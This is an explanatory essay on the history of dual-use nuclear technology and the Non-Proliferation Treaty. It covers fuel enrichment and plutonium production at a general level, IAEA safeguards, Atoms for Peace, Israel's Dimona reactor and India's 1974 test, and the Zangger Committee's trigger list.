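# The spread of dual-use nuclear technology and the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

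## Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology, and what the treaty says

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. A reactor built for electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can use the same machines to enrich it for a weapon, and an engineer trained in one kind of work knows a good deal about the other. From the 1950s, the leading nuclear states widely shared reactors, fuel and training. In 1968 they made that sharing part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose main purpose was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

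The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Proliferation means the spread of nuclear weapons, or of programmes to build them, to more states. Nearly every country belongs to the treaty, but India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that another 21 countries might develop nuclear weapons within a decade. In *The NPT at 50* (2018), the policy analyst Sara Kutchesfahani counts nine nuclear-armed states and gives the treaty part of the credit for the low number. By itself, the gap between forecast and outcome proves little about the treaty's effect, since many members may never have wanted a bomb.

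Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that renounce nuclear weapons gain access to nuclear technology, and the states that already had the weapons promise to help them and to negotiate about disarmament. But a country that takes up the offer in full, with reactors, fuel plants and trained staff, ends up closer to a weapon than a country that ignores it. This raises the question of whether a treaty that spreads a technology can also steer its use. Scholars still dispute whether the sharing caused any proliferation, though the physics explains why people suspected it.

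### Fission, and the two routes to bomb material

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238. Almost all the rest is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form (isotope) with three fewer neutrons. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist John Holdren, describes the effects of that difference. When a free neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits, or fissions, into two large fragments, releasing a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. A reactor holds this chain reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow explosively. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction alone because it absorbs too many neutrons without splitting.

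For weapons purposes, fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Neither occurs naturally in a usable form, and obtaining it is often the slowest part of a weapons programme. There are two ways to do so.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Most plants now use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that push the heavier molecules of a uranium gas outwards. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them. Most power reactors run on uranium with about 5 percent uranium-235, some advanced designs work best close to 20 percent, and weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna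 that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, classifies uranium as low-enriched below 20 percent and highly enriched at 20 percent or above.

The plutonium route begins in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. Some of that plutonium fissions in the reactor and adds to its output. The rest stays in the spent fuel, the highly radioactive material that operators remove after use. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel, and the plutonium can then go into new reactor fuel or into weapons. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide. A country with reactors but no reprocessing plant therefore still faces a large obstacle to making plutonium weapons.

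Research reactors serve science and medicine, but some use uranium enriched to 90 percent to make medical isotopes, so even weapon-grade material has a civilian use. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, using less enriched fuel shifts the concern from the fuel itself to plutonium, because the core then contains more uranium-238, some of which becomes plutonium.

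### How close a fuel programme comes to a bomb

The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains. The difference is how long the uranium circulates through the centrifuges and how they are arranged.

Holdren calculates that a plant has done 71 percent of the work of enriching natural uranium to bomb-grade, 93 percent uranium-235, by the time it reaches the 5 percent used in ordinary reactor fuel. A rough count of atoms shows why. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To raise the uranium-235 share to 5 percent, a plant must remove about 860 of the uranium-238 atoms, which leaves only about 130 to remove. This count exaggerates a little, because real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste and because enrichment work depends on more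 than the number of atoms removed.

The problem is made worse by scale, because power reactors use tonnes of fuel every year and a weapon needs far less material. According to Holdren's figures, a plant that can supply one large power reactor has much more capacity than a small weapons programme would need. A country can therefore have a sound commercial reason to build such a plant and still alarm its neighbours.

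Specialists use the term "latency" for a state's ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without having decided to. Latency can be a by-product of a large nuclear electricity industry, or a government can seek it deliberately as insurance. The machines look the same in both cases. Analysts often measure part of latency as "breakout" time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time depends on the number and quality of the state's centrifuges, and on how much uranium it has already enriched and to what level.

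Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough nuclear material for one weapon. Estimates of it are useful to negotiators, but they leave out the work of turning the material into a functioning weapon, which can take longer than producing it. They may also be based on the wrong plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American estimate for Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although American officials thought a secret plant more likely.

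### Who promises what to whom

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so any other country with nuclear weapons would have to give them up to join.

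| Article | Who promises | What they promise | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | To hand nuclear weapons to nobody, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain them | All other members |
| II | All non-nuclear-weapon members | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them | All other members |
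| III | All non-nuclear-weapon members | To accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities | All other members, with the IAEA as checker |
| III | All members, as exporters | To supply nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to produce or process it, to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | All other members |
| IV | All members | To respect every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and to share equipment, materials and knowledge | Each other, with special regard to non-nuclear-weapon members and developing regions |
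| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament | Each other |
| X | Any member that wants to leave | To give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests | All other members and the UN Security Council |

Article II of the treaty forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon, but the treaty does not define the word. Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right", on condition that its use conforms with Articles I and II. Neither Article II nor Article IV mentions enrichment or reprocessing. On a plain reading, a member that places its enrichment or reprocessing plants under safeguards can acquire nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly, without violating the treaty. Others read the condition in Article IV more strictly, and this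 disagreement is central to the conflict over Iran's enrichment.

Members of the 1968 treaty undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information, and Article III adds that safeguards must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article V goes further and promises non-nuclear-weapon members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at the lowest possible price and with no charge for research. The drafters evidently thought that an explosive could be a civilian product as long as the recipient did not control the device.

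The promise in Article VI is weak by comparison. Kutchesfahani traces its wording to the negotiations, in which India and Sweden wanted to tie non-proliferation to concrete steps such as a freeze on weapon production. The United States and the Soviet Union refused, and Mexico proposed negotiations "in good faith" as a compromise. The article sets no deadline and names nobody to verify progress, and these omissions have caused recurring disputes at the treaty's review conferences. The non-nuclear-weapon states also asked for guarantees against nuclear attack, but no article of the treaty provides them. An Argentine ambassador called the whole arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed".

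That complaint has force, but the weaker states also gained a promise from their neighbours not to acquire nuclear weapons. For a country whose main fear is the rival next door, that promise, made in Article II, may be worth more than anything the five nuclear-weapon states could offer, provided that someone verifies compliance.

Article X, which sets out how a member may withdraw, leaves the largest gap. It attaches no consequence to withdrawal and does not require a departing state to return the equipment and material it acquired as a member or keep them under inspection. A government could in principle enjoy the benefits of Article IV for years and then give three months' notice. Kutchesfahani explains that the notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to respond, but the article does not oblige the Council to act.

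### How ordinary safeguards work

The treaty relies for inspections on the IAEA, which governments had founded in 1957, and obliges each non-nuclear-weapon member to conclude a safeguards agreement with it. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines the standard contract, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, as covering all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory or under its control anywhere. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items, such as a reactor that another country supplied on that condition. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but all of them have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, partly to calm fears that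 inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

A state first declares to the IAEA its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and supplies design information so that inspectors know what they are looking at. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover mines and ore mills. Under the original rule, a state did not have to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in, so it could lawfully build nearly all of it first. In 1992 the agency's Board of Governors approved a stricter version, which requires the information as soon as the state decides to build.

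The IAEA plans its checks around the "significant quantity" of missing material, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. These amounts allow for losses in processing.

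People often mistake the IAEA's significant quantity for the minimum amount of material a bomb requires, as George Moore points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. Moore sees this as an arguable gap in the system. The cost of inspections seems to be part of the reason the IAEA keeps its higher figure.

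Accounting comes next, and it resembles the stocktaking of a warehouse. For a given period the inspectors compare what should be in a facility with what is there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a power reactor, because fuel comes in solid assemblies that an inspector can count. It is weakest at enrichment and reprocessing plants, where a loss would matter most, because they handle gases, liquids and powders, and every measurement carries an error. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if none was stolen.

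Seals and cameras partly make up for that weakness. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what has moved. Inspectors also take samples and compare a plant with its declared design. The agency summarized the year's work at a conference in Vienna in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

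How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the nuclear material into bomb components. The IAEA's estimates range from days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form to between three and twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In recent years the agency has also looked at each country as a whole. Without considering the country's intentions, its analysts map the technically plausible paths by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency gives the most attention to short paths and to those that involve enrichment or reprocessing.

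The IAEA draws a conclusion for each state every year. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. For 61 others that had accepted the same inspection powers, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. The stronger conclusion requires an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model that lets the agency look for undeclared activities. The model was developed largely because of Iraq. Without an Additional Protocol, inspectors have much less information for judging whether a state's declaration is complete.

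Safeguards have smaller gaps as well. In June 2025, thirteen states with little or no nuclear material still had an outdated protocol that suspends most checks, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. Three treaty members had no comprehensive agreement in force at that date, although the EU (2026) told the Board that Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military purpose that the treaty allows, such as submarine fuel, once it has made an arrangement with the agency. Using any of these gaps to build a bomb would not be easy. The submarine exception seems the most serious because it can involve highly enriched uranium.

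If inspectors find something wrong, or a state keeps them out, the Director General reports to the 35-member Board of Governors. The governments on the Board, which can include the state's allies and trading partners, vote on whether the facts amount to non-compliance, meaning a breach of the safeguards agreement. If they do, under the IAEA's Statute the Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and a resolution by the Board of the IAEA (2026) repeated the finding a year later. Reports on Iran now go to the Board and the Security Council at the same time, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) did in February.

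The agency has no power to stop a violation. Its glossary describes the aim as deterrence "through the risk of early detection" and says that absolute assurance is impossible. This deterrence depends on what happens after detection, which is up to the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force but has no duty to do either. Its five permanent members are also the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and any of them can veto a response.

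## Atoms for Peace: sharing before the treaty

The first American plan for controlling nuclear energy was much stricter than the treaty of 1968. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the State Department, asked five consultants for a proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished that March, started from the fact that civilian and military work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

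The consultants first considered a system in which each country would own its reactors and fuel plants, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors. They unanimously rejected this arrangement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty roughly adopted two decades later. A single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check up on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would miss any method they had never heard of. The consultants worried most about rivalry. As long as competing states ran plants that could be turned to weapons, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

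*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run every plant that could produce bomb material and do its own research. Individual countries would handle safer activities. This arrangement would make violations easy to recognise. The report points out that if only the authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be illegal, whatever the ore was for. Once the plan was in full operation, no country, including the United States, would legally own atomic weapons.

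### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, to lead the negotiations. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States would keep its own bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning the weapons first and then discussing how to verify the ban. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and it went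 no further.

The original plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes, which have taken much of the blame. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Moscow had been cautiously interested in the original version and rejected Baruch's at once. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he agreed to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal in November 1946, after Americans criticised it for having none. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

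The plan also had a technical weakness, because it relied on uranium being scarce enough for one body to control, and by the 1950s prospectors had found that it was not. An international authority could still have owned the reactors and enrichment plants, but a country that wanted to cheat could have found ore more easily.

### What Eisenhower proposed

With no agreement in place, the United States relied on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in effect banned nuclear exports. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the American programme, made exceptions for small amounts of radioactive material sent to foreign hospitals and laboratories, but even these caused arguments. The historian Krige recounts in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* that Lewis Strauss, a member of the AEC, was alarmed when a Norwegian military laboratory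 requested a single millicurie of radioactive iron. One of the researchers there might have been a communist. By 1954 Strauss chaired the AEC and was forecasting electricity "too cheap to meter".

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and would soon be able to offer reactors to other countries. American officials feared that the Soviets would win over the developing world if the United States had nothing to offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

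In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, delivered on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments hand over uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new agency under the United Nations. The agency would guard this material and distribute it for medicine, farming and, above all, electricity in countries short of power. Material given to the agency would no longer be available for bombs. He presented the plan as a way around the deadlock of 1946, since it could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with attempting worldwide inspection. It would thus start with less inspection than the consultants of 1946 had considered, though they had thought inspection too weak on its own.

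Eisenhower wanted to slow the arms race, but his aides also saw a chance to put Moscow at a disadvantage. Krige quotes a suggestion that the United States contribute an amount it could spare but the Soviet Union would find "difficult" to match. If the Soviets matched it, they would drain their arsenal, and if they refused, they would look like the obstacle to peace. The speech also drew attention away from a huge American build-up. Krige lists the outcry over the Bravo hydrogen bomb test as another cause, but he misdates the test to March 1953. It took place in March 1954, after the speech. There were also commercial reasons, as the AEC was trying to interest reluctant American companies in nuclear power and the government wanted to keep its access to foreign uranium.

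The Soviet Union did not accept the part of the plan that might have shrunk the arsenals, and only the sharing of nuclear technology went ahead. The American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office.

### How much the United States shared

In August 1954 Congress changed the law to allow exports of nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The new international agency would take years to set up, so the government meanwhile made agreements with one country at a time.

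By February 1957, the United States had negotiated 43 agreements, according to a progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957). Thirty-three countries had agreements covering research reactors, among them Israel, Iran, Pakistan, Brazil, Argentina and South Korea, and twelve countries had ordered sixteen reactors from American companies. Agreements with eight countries covered power reactors, but these reactors sold slowly. In this first phase, the United States exported mostly knowledge and small research reactors.

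The United States trained foreign scientists and engineers as well as supplying reactors. A school for foreign engineers opened at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago in March 1955, and the laboratories at Oak Ridge taught the handling of radioactive isotopes. Half of the 30 scientists on the Oak Ridge course that began in September 1956 were foreigners, from 13 countries. The government also created demand where there had been little. An American exhibit with working models and a 30-foot-high reactor diagram drew nearly two million visitors at a New Delhi trade fair in late 1955.

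The largest single release of information came at the United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. Scientists submitted more than a thousand papers, and the published proceedings filled sixteen volumes, one of which covered reactor technology and the chemical processing of fuel. Soviet and American researchers discussed reactors fairly openly for the first time since the war. To prepare for such exchanges and to help American industry, the AEC had reviewed 25,000 secret technical reports by February 1956 and fully declassified about a third. Krige argues that the conference was also a way of gathering intelligence, because each side could judge the other's progress from what its scientists were willing to discuss. That may have benefited the United States, but it did not make a published paper on reprocessing any less useful to a country that wanted plutonium for a bomb.

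The fuel became more dangerous. At first the United States generally limited the uranium it exported to 20 percent uranium-235, apart from small amounts for research and for reactors that tested materials. The limit did not last, because more highly enriched fuel makes a small reactor more powerful and needs replacing less often. Von Hippel's *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors to about 40 countries in roughly a decade, and that by the mid-1970s most of these reactors ran on uranium that could be used in a weapon. The United States has exported about 22,600 kg of highly enriched uranium since 1957, according to a 2014 Nuclear Regulatory Commission document cited by Breaking Energy. Depending on its enrichment, that is between 180 and 840 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The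 total covers more than half a century, so only part of it was exported before the treaty.

Some officials saw the danger at the time. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, the physicist who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, told the State Department that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association history, the government persisted because officials were overconfident that they could control what other countries did with the technology, and paid too little attention to why those countries might want a bomb.

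### The IAEA and its first safeguards

A conference in New York unanimously approved the Statute of the IAEA in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957. It had neither ownership of dangerous plants, which the 1946 consultants had wanted, nor the automatic penalties Baruch had proposed. It was supposed to have fuel, and Eisenhower promised it 5,000 kg of uranium-235, a quarter of the amount he had set aside for use abroad.

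But few countries had a reason to get their fuel through the agency in Vienna. A progress report that Lay, the secretary of the National Security Council, circulated in 1958 shows the problem (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). American law did not allow the government to sell to the agency on better terms than to domestic buyers, so the agency would struggle to compete with Washington's own bilateral agreements. By then the government considered its programme of such agreements "about complete". The fuel bank at the centre of the 1953 speech never became an important supplier, and inspection gradually became the agency's best-known work.

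At first, the agency could inspect only projects that it had supplied itself, or that a government or supplier had asked it to inspect. Its first set of rules, in 1961, applied only to reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. It added larger reactors in 1964, but had no standard procedures for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium, until 1966, nine years after it was founded.

The inspection rights in the American agreements were also largely untested. As of February 1957, the United States had not carried out a single inspection under them. Officials had also noticed that their instructions told them to prevent the misuse of material the United States supplied but did not mention the plutonium that foreign reactors would make from it. A year later, American teams had visited six reactors without difficulty, but finding and training enough inspectors for a worldwide system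 remained "a formidable problem".

Close allies got easier terms. Six Western European countries had just formed Euratom, a joint nuclear organisation, and the United States agreed to let Euratom run its own safeguards on American material, subject to consultation and agreed principles. The head of the IAEA, Sterling Cole, thought his agency should run them. The State Department and the AEC replied that IAEA inspection of Euratom was politically impossible for the time being, and that these countries' ties to the United States justified an exception. They expected other countries to complain.

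### Israel's French reactor

Israel took part in Atoms for Peace, and the United States supplied its first research reactor, at Soreq. Israel's weapons programme depended on a much larger reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, which France secretly agreed to build in October 1957. French companies also helped with an underground plant for separating plutonium. France and Israel had fought together against Egypt in the 1956 Suez war, and France was developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1960. Norway sold Israel the heavy water that the reactor needed, in return for a promise to use it peacefully.

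No treaty prohibited the French agreement with Israel, and it did not put Dimona under the safeguards of the IAEA, which was a few months old. American intelligence identified the site only in 1960, and that December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research. American experts visited in most years from 1961 to 1969, on tours that Israel controlled. They found no proof of weapons work, but they never saw the plutonium plant. Cooperation with the United States continued, and in 1965 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on proposed agreements with Israel and several other countries. Historians generally believe that Israel had its first usable devices by the war of June 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons.

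The Arms Control Association history lists Israel among the countries that diverted American assistance to military purposes. Training and published research may well have helped Israeli scientists, but France supplied the reactor and the separation plant, for reasons of alliance that had little to do with Eisenhower's programme. Israel could probably have built its bomb without Atoms for Peace. American restraint alone could have had only a limited effect, because by the late 1950s Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union could all supply nuclear technology, and a country refused by one might find another supplier.

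### How sharing became Article IV

The United States proposed a draft treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union followed in September. Both drafts aimed mainly to prevent the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons. For more than a year the two governments argued about American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to them. The plans had faded by the end of 1966, and the main remaining arguments were with the countries being asked to renounce the bomb.

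Non-nuclear countries had been bargaining over the treaty from the start. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. West Germany, Italy and Japan were building nuclear industries and worried that the treaty would handicap them against American and British competitors. Developing countries wanted to be sure they would still get the technology they had been promised since 1953.

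In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty, in which Article IV mostly protected existing freedoms. It said that nothing in the treaty would affect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and that members could take part in exchanges of information. Mexico wanted a duty to help, and the draft of January 1968 said that members able to do so "shall" cooperate in developing peaceful uses. Non-nuclear countries obtained more at the General Assembly that spring, and the final version extended the exchanges to cover equipment and materials as well as information and mentioned the needs of developing regions.

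Inspection was harder to settle. The drafts of August 1967 left the safeguards article blank because Euratom's members did not want IAEA inspectors to replace their own. Washington had made an exception for them in 1958, and they now expected to keep it. A compromise in January 1968 let countries conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom could keep its inspectors and the IAEA would verify their findings.

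Suppliers were already doing most of what Article IV required when the treaty was written. The Arms Control Association history describes the whole treaty as "a refined, negotiated expression of Atoms for Peace". When it opened for signature in July 1968, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran all had a foreign-supplied research reactor running or under construction. Article IV cannot have caused those transfers, but it could have encouraged later ones, and several of these countries obtained their most important weapons technology after 1970. Before 1968, access to nuclear technology was a favour that a supplier could grant or refuse to suit its foreign policy. Article IV gave members that were refused access a basis for arguing that the supplier was breaking the treaty.

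## India: a bomb test from a reactor supplied for peaceful use

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert of Rajasthan. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, and the reactor used heavy water sold by the United States. India had promised both countries to use their help for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that it had done so. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test broke none of the treaty's rules. The exporting countries responded with stricter export rules, and in 2008 they exempted India from the most important of them.

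### From the Canadian reactor to the test

Canada agreed in 1955 to provide India with a reactor based on its own NRX research reactor, according to the Nuclear Museum in the United States. The reactor, CIRUS, started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in July 1960. The United States had agreed in 1956 to supply the heavy water, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable the American embassy in New Delhi sent on the day of the test.

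Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. This allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so India needed neither an enrichment plant nor a foreign supplier of enriched fuel. A research reactor of this kind also suits a weapons programme, because its operators can remove the fuel early, before forms of plutonium less suitable for bombs build up.

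India made separate promises to Canada, which supplied the reactor, and the United States, which supplied the heavy water. In the Canadian agreement, quoted by Abraham and Ramana, two scholars of the Indian programme, India promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The American contract of March 1960 limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", as the State Department (1970) later reminded its embassy. Neither supplier secured serious inspection rights, and Canada made its agreement before the IAEA existed. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, describes the safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water as weak.

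Indian scientists learned much of their nuclear work abroad. More than a thousand trained at American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974, and others trained in Canada. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's programme, presided over the Geneva conference of 1955, whose published papers covered reprocessing. India built a reprocessing plant at Trombay with some design help from an American company and opened it in 1964. According to CNDP (2022), an Indian anti-nuclear coalition, that plant separated the plutonium for the 1974 test from CIRUS fuel. No single foreign contribution looked like a bomb programme, and India made the explosive device itself.

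Canada had years of warning. In 1968 its officials found signs that India might be developing a nuclear device. The Indian news site Firstpost reports an estimate from that year that India could produce up to 12 kg of plutonium annually, 1.5 times the IAEA's "significant quantity". Around 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau directly warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator believed that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

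American intelligence agencies judged in August 1972 that India could produce a device within a year of deciding to, and that the odds of such a decision were "roughly even". Their reporting on the subject then fell off during the 20 months before the test. An internal review in July 1974 found "no sense of urgency" and suggested that this might reflect policymakers' attitudes. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, saw little value in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stronger safeguards on CIRUS might have produced clearer evidence, but it is doubtful that Washington would have acted on it.

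### The "peaceful nuclear explosion"

On the day of the test, India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, telephoned the embassy to announce a peaceful nuclear explosion. He told Schneider, the deputy head of the mission, that India was "firmly committed" to using nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and could not afford a military programme. He said India had stayed out of the treaty because it opposed discrimination against countries without nuclear weapons.

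A peaceful nuclear explosion seemed less strange then than it does now. Since the late 1950s American engineers had studied nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas, and the Soviet Union had a large, similar programme. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members the benefits of such explosions. India could argue that the great powers treated some nuclear explosions as civilian engineering. Abraham and Ramana point to a further motive for the label. The plutonium came from CIRUS, so if India had called the device a weapon, it would have admitted breaking its promise to Canada.

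The treaty gives this argument less support than Article V alone suggests. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon members to make "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, and Article V left the device under the control of a nuclear-weapon state. If India had been a member, its test would have been a violation whatever India called it. The rule exists because a device that can excavate a harbour can also destroy a city. The State Department made the same point in 1970, when it called the technology of peaceful explosives "indistinguishable" from that of weapons.

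India's promises to Canada and the United States were vague, since neither mentioned explosives. The nuclear analyst Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, considers that the Canadian agreement may have permitted a peaceful explosion but that the American one expressly ruled it out. However, the American heavy-water contract contains no explicit ban. That came in a diplomatic note of November 1970, ten years after the sale, in which the United States told India that it would not accept any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. India rejected that reading, and it had a fair point about the wording, especially as the Americans were themselves promoting peaceful explosions when they signed the contract. But India went ahead with the test knowing how both suppliers understood its promises.

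Historians disagree about whether India meant the test as a step towards an arsenal. *The Imagined Arsenal*, a study based on archival documents, describes interpretations ranging from a step in a long-term strategic plan to a gesture prompted by domestic politics and foreign policy. According to the National Security Archive, the government did not make the basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with a long-term plan. The physicist Raja Ramanna, who helped lead the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. In May 1998 India carried out more nuclear tests and declared itself a nuclear-armed state.

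### New rules among the exporters

The suppliers at first reacted separately. Canada stopped providing reactor fuel and equipment. According to Hungarian diplomatic documents described by the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union had tried to talk India out of testing, but it did not criticise the test afterwards and stepped in to replace the Canadian supplies. The American response was mild. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, visited New Delhi in October 1974 and described his talks as "frank but very warm" in a report that Scowcroft (1974) passed to President Ford.

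Some American officials wanted a firmer response. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, written that August, argued that the government had to raise the issue of the heavy water with India because other countries tempted to build a bomb would be watching. Even so, it advised waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur, a power station the United States had supplied. Each supplier had commercial and diplomatic reasons to hold back, and one that imposed a penalty could lose its customer to a competitor, so restrictions would be effective only if most suppliers agreed to them.

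Exporting countries had already begun work on a common rule. Article III of the treaty requires safeguards on exports of "especially designed or prepared" nuclear equipment but does not list the equipment. Fifteen countries met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what the phrase covered (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Their "trigger list" names items whose export triggers the requirement for safeguards. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, still maintains the list and has 39 member governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

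The trigger list left a large gap, because a buyer had to accept safeguards only on the imported equipment and the material that went through it, and could lawfully run another plant next door without any inspection. The committee also worked from the text of the treaty, which France, a major exporter, had not joined.

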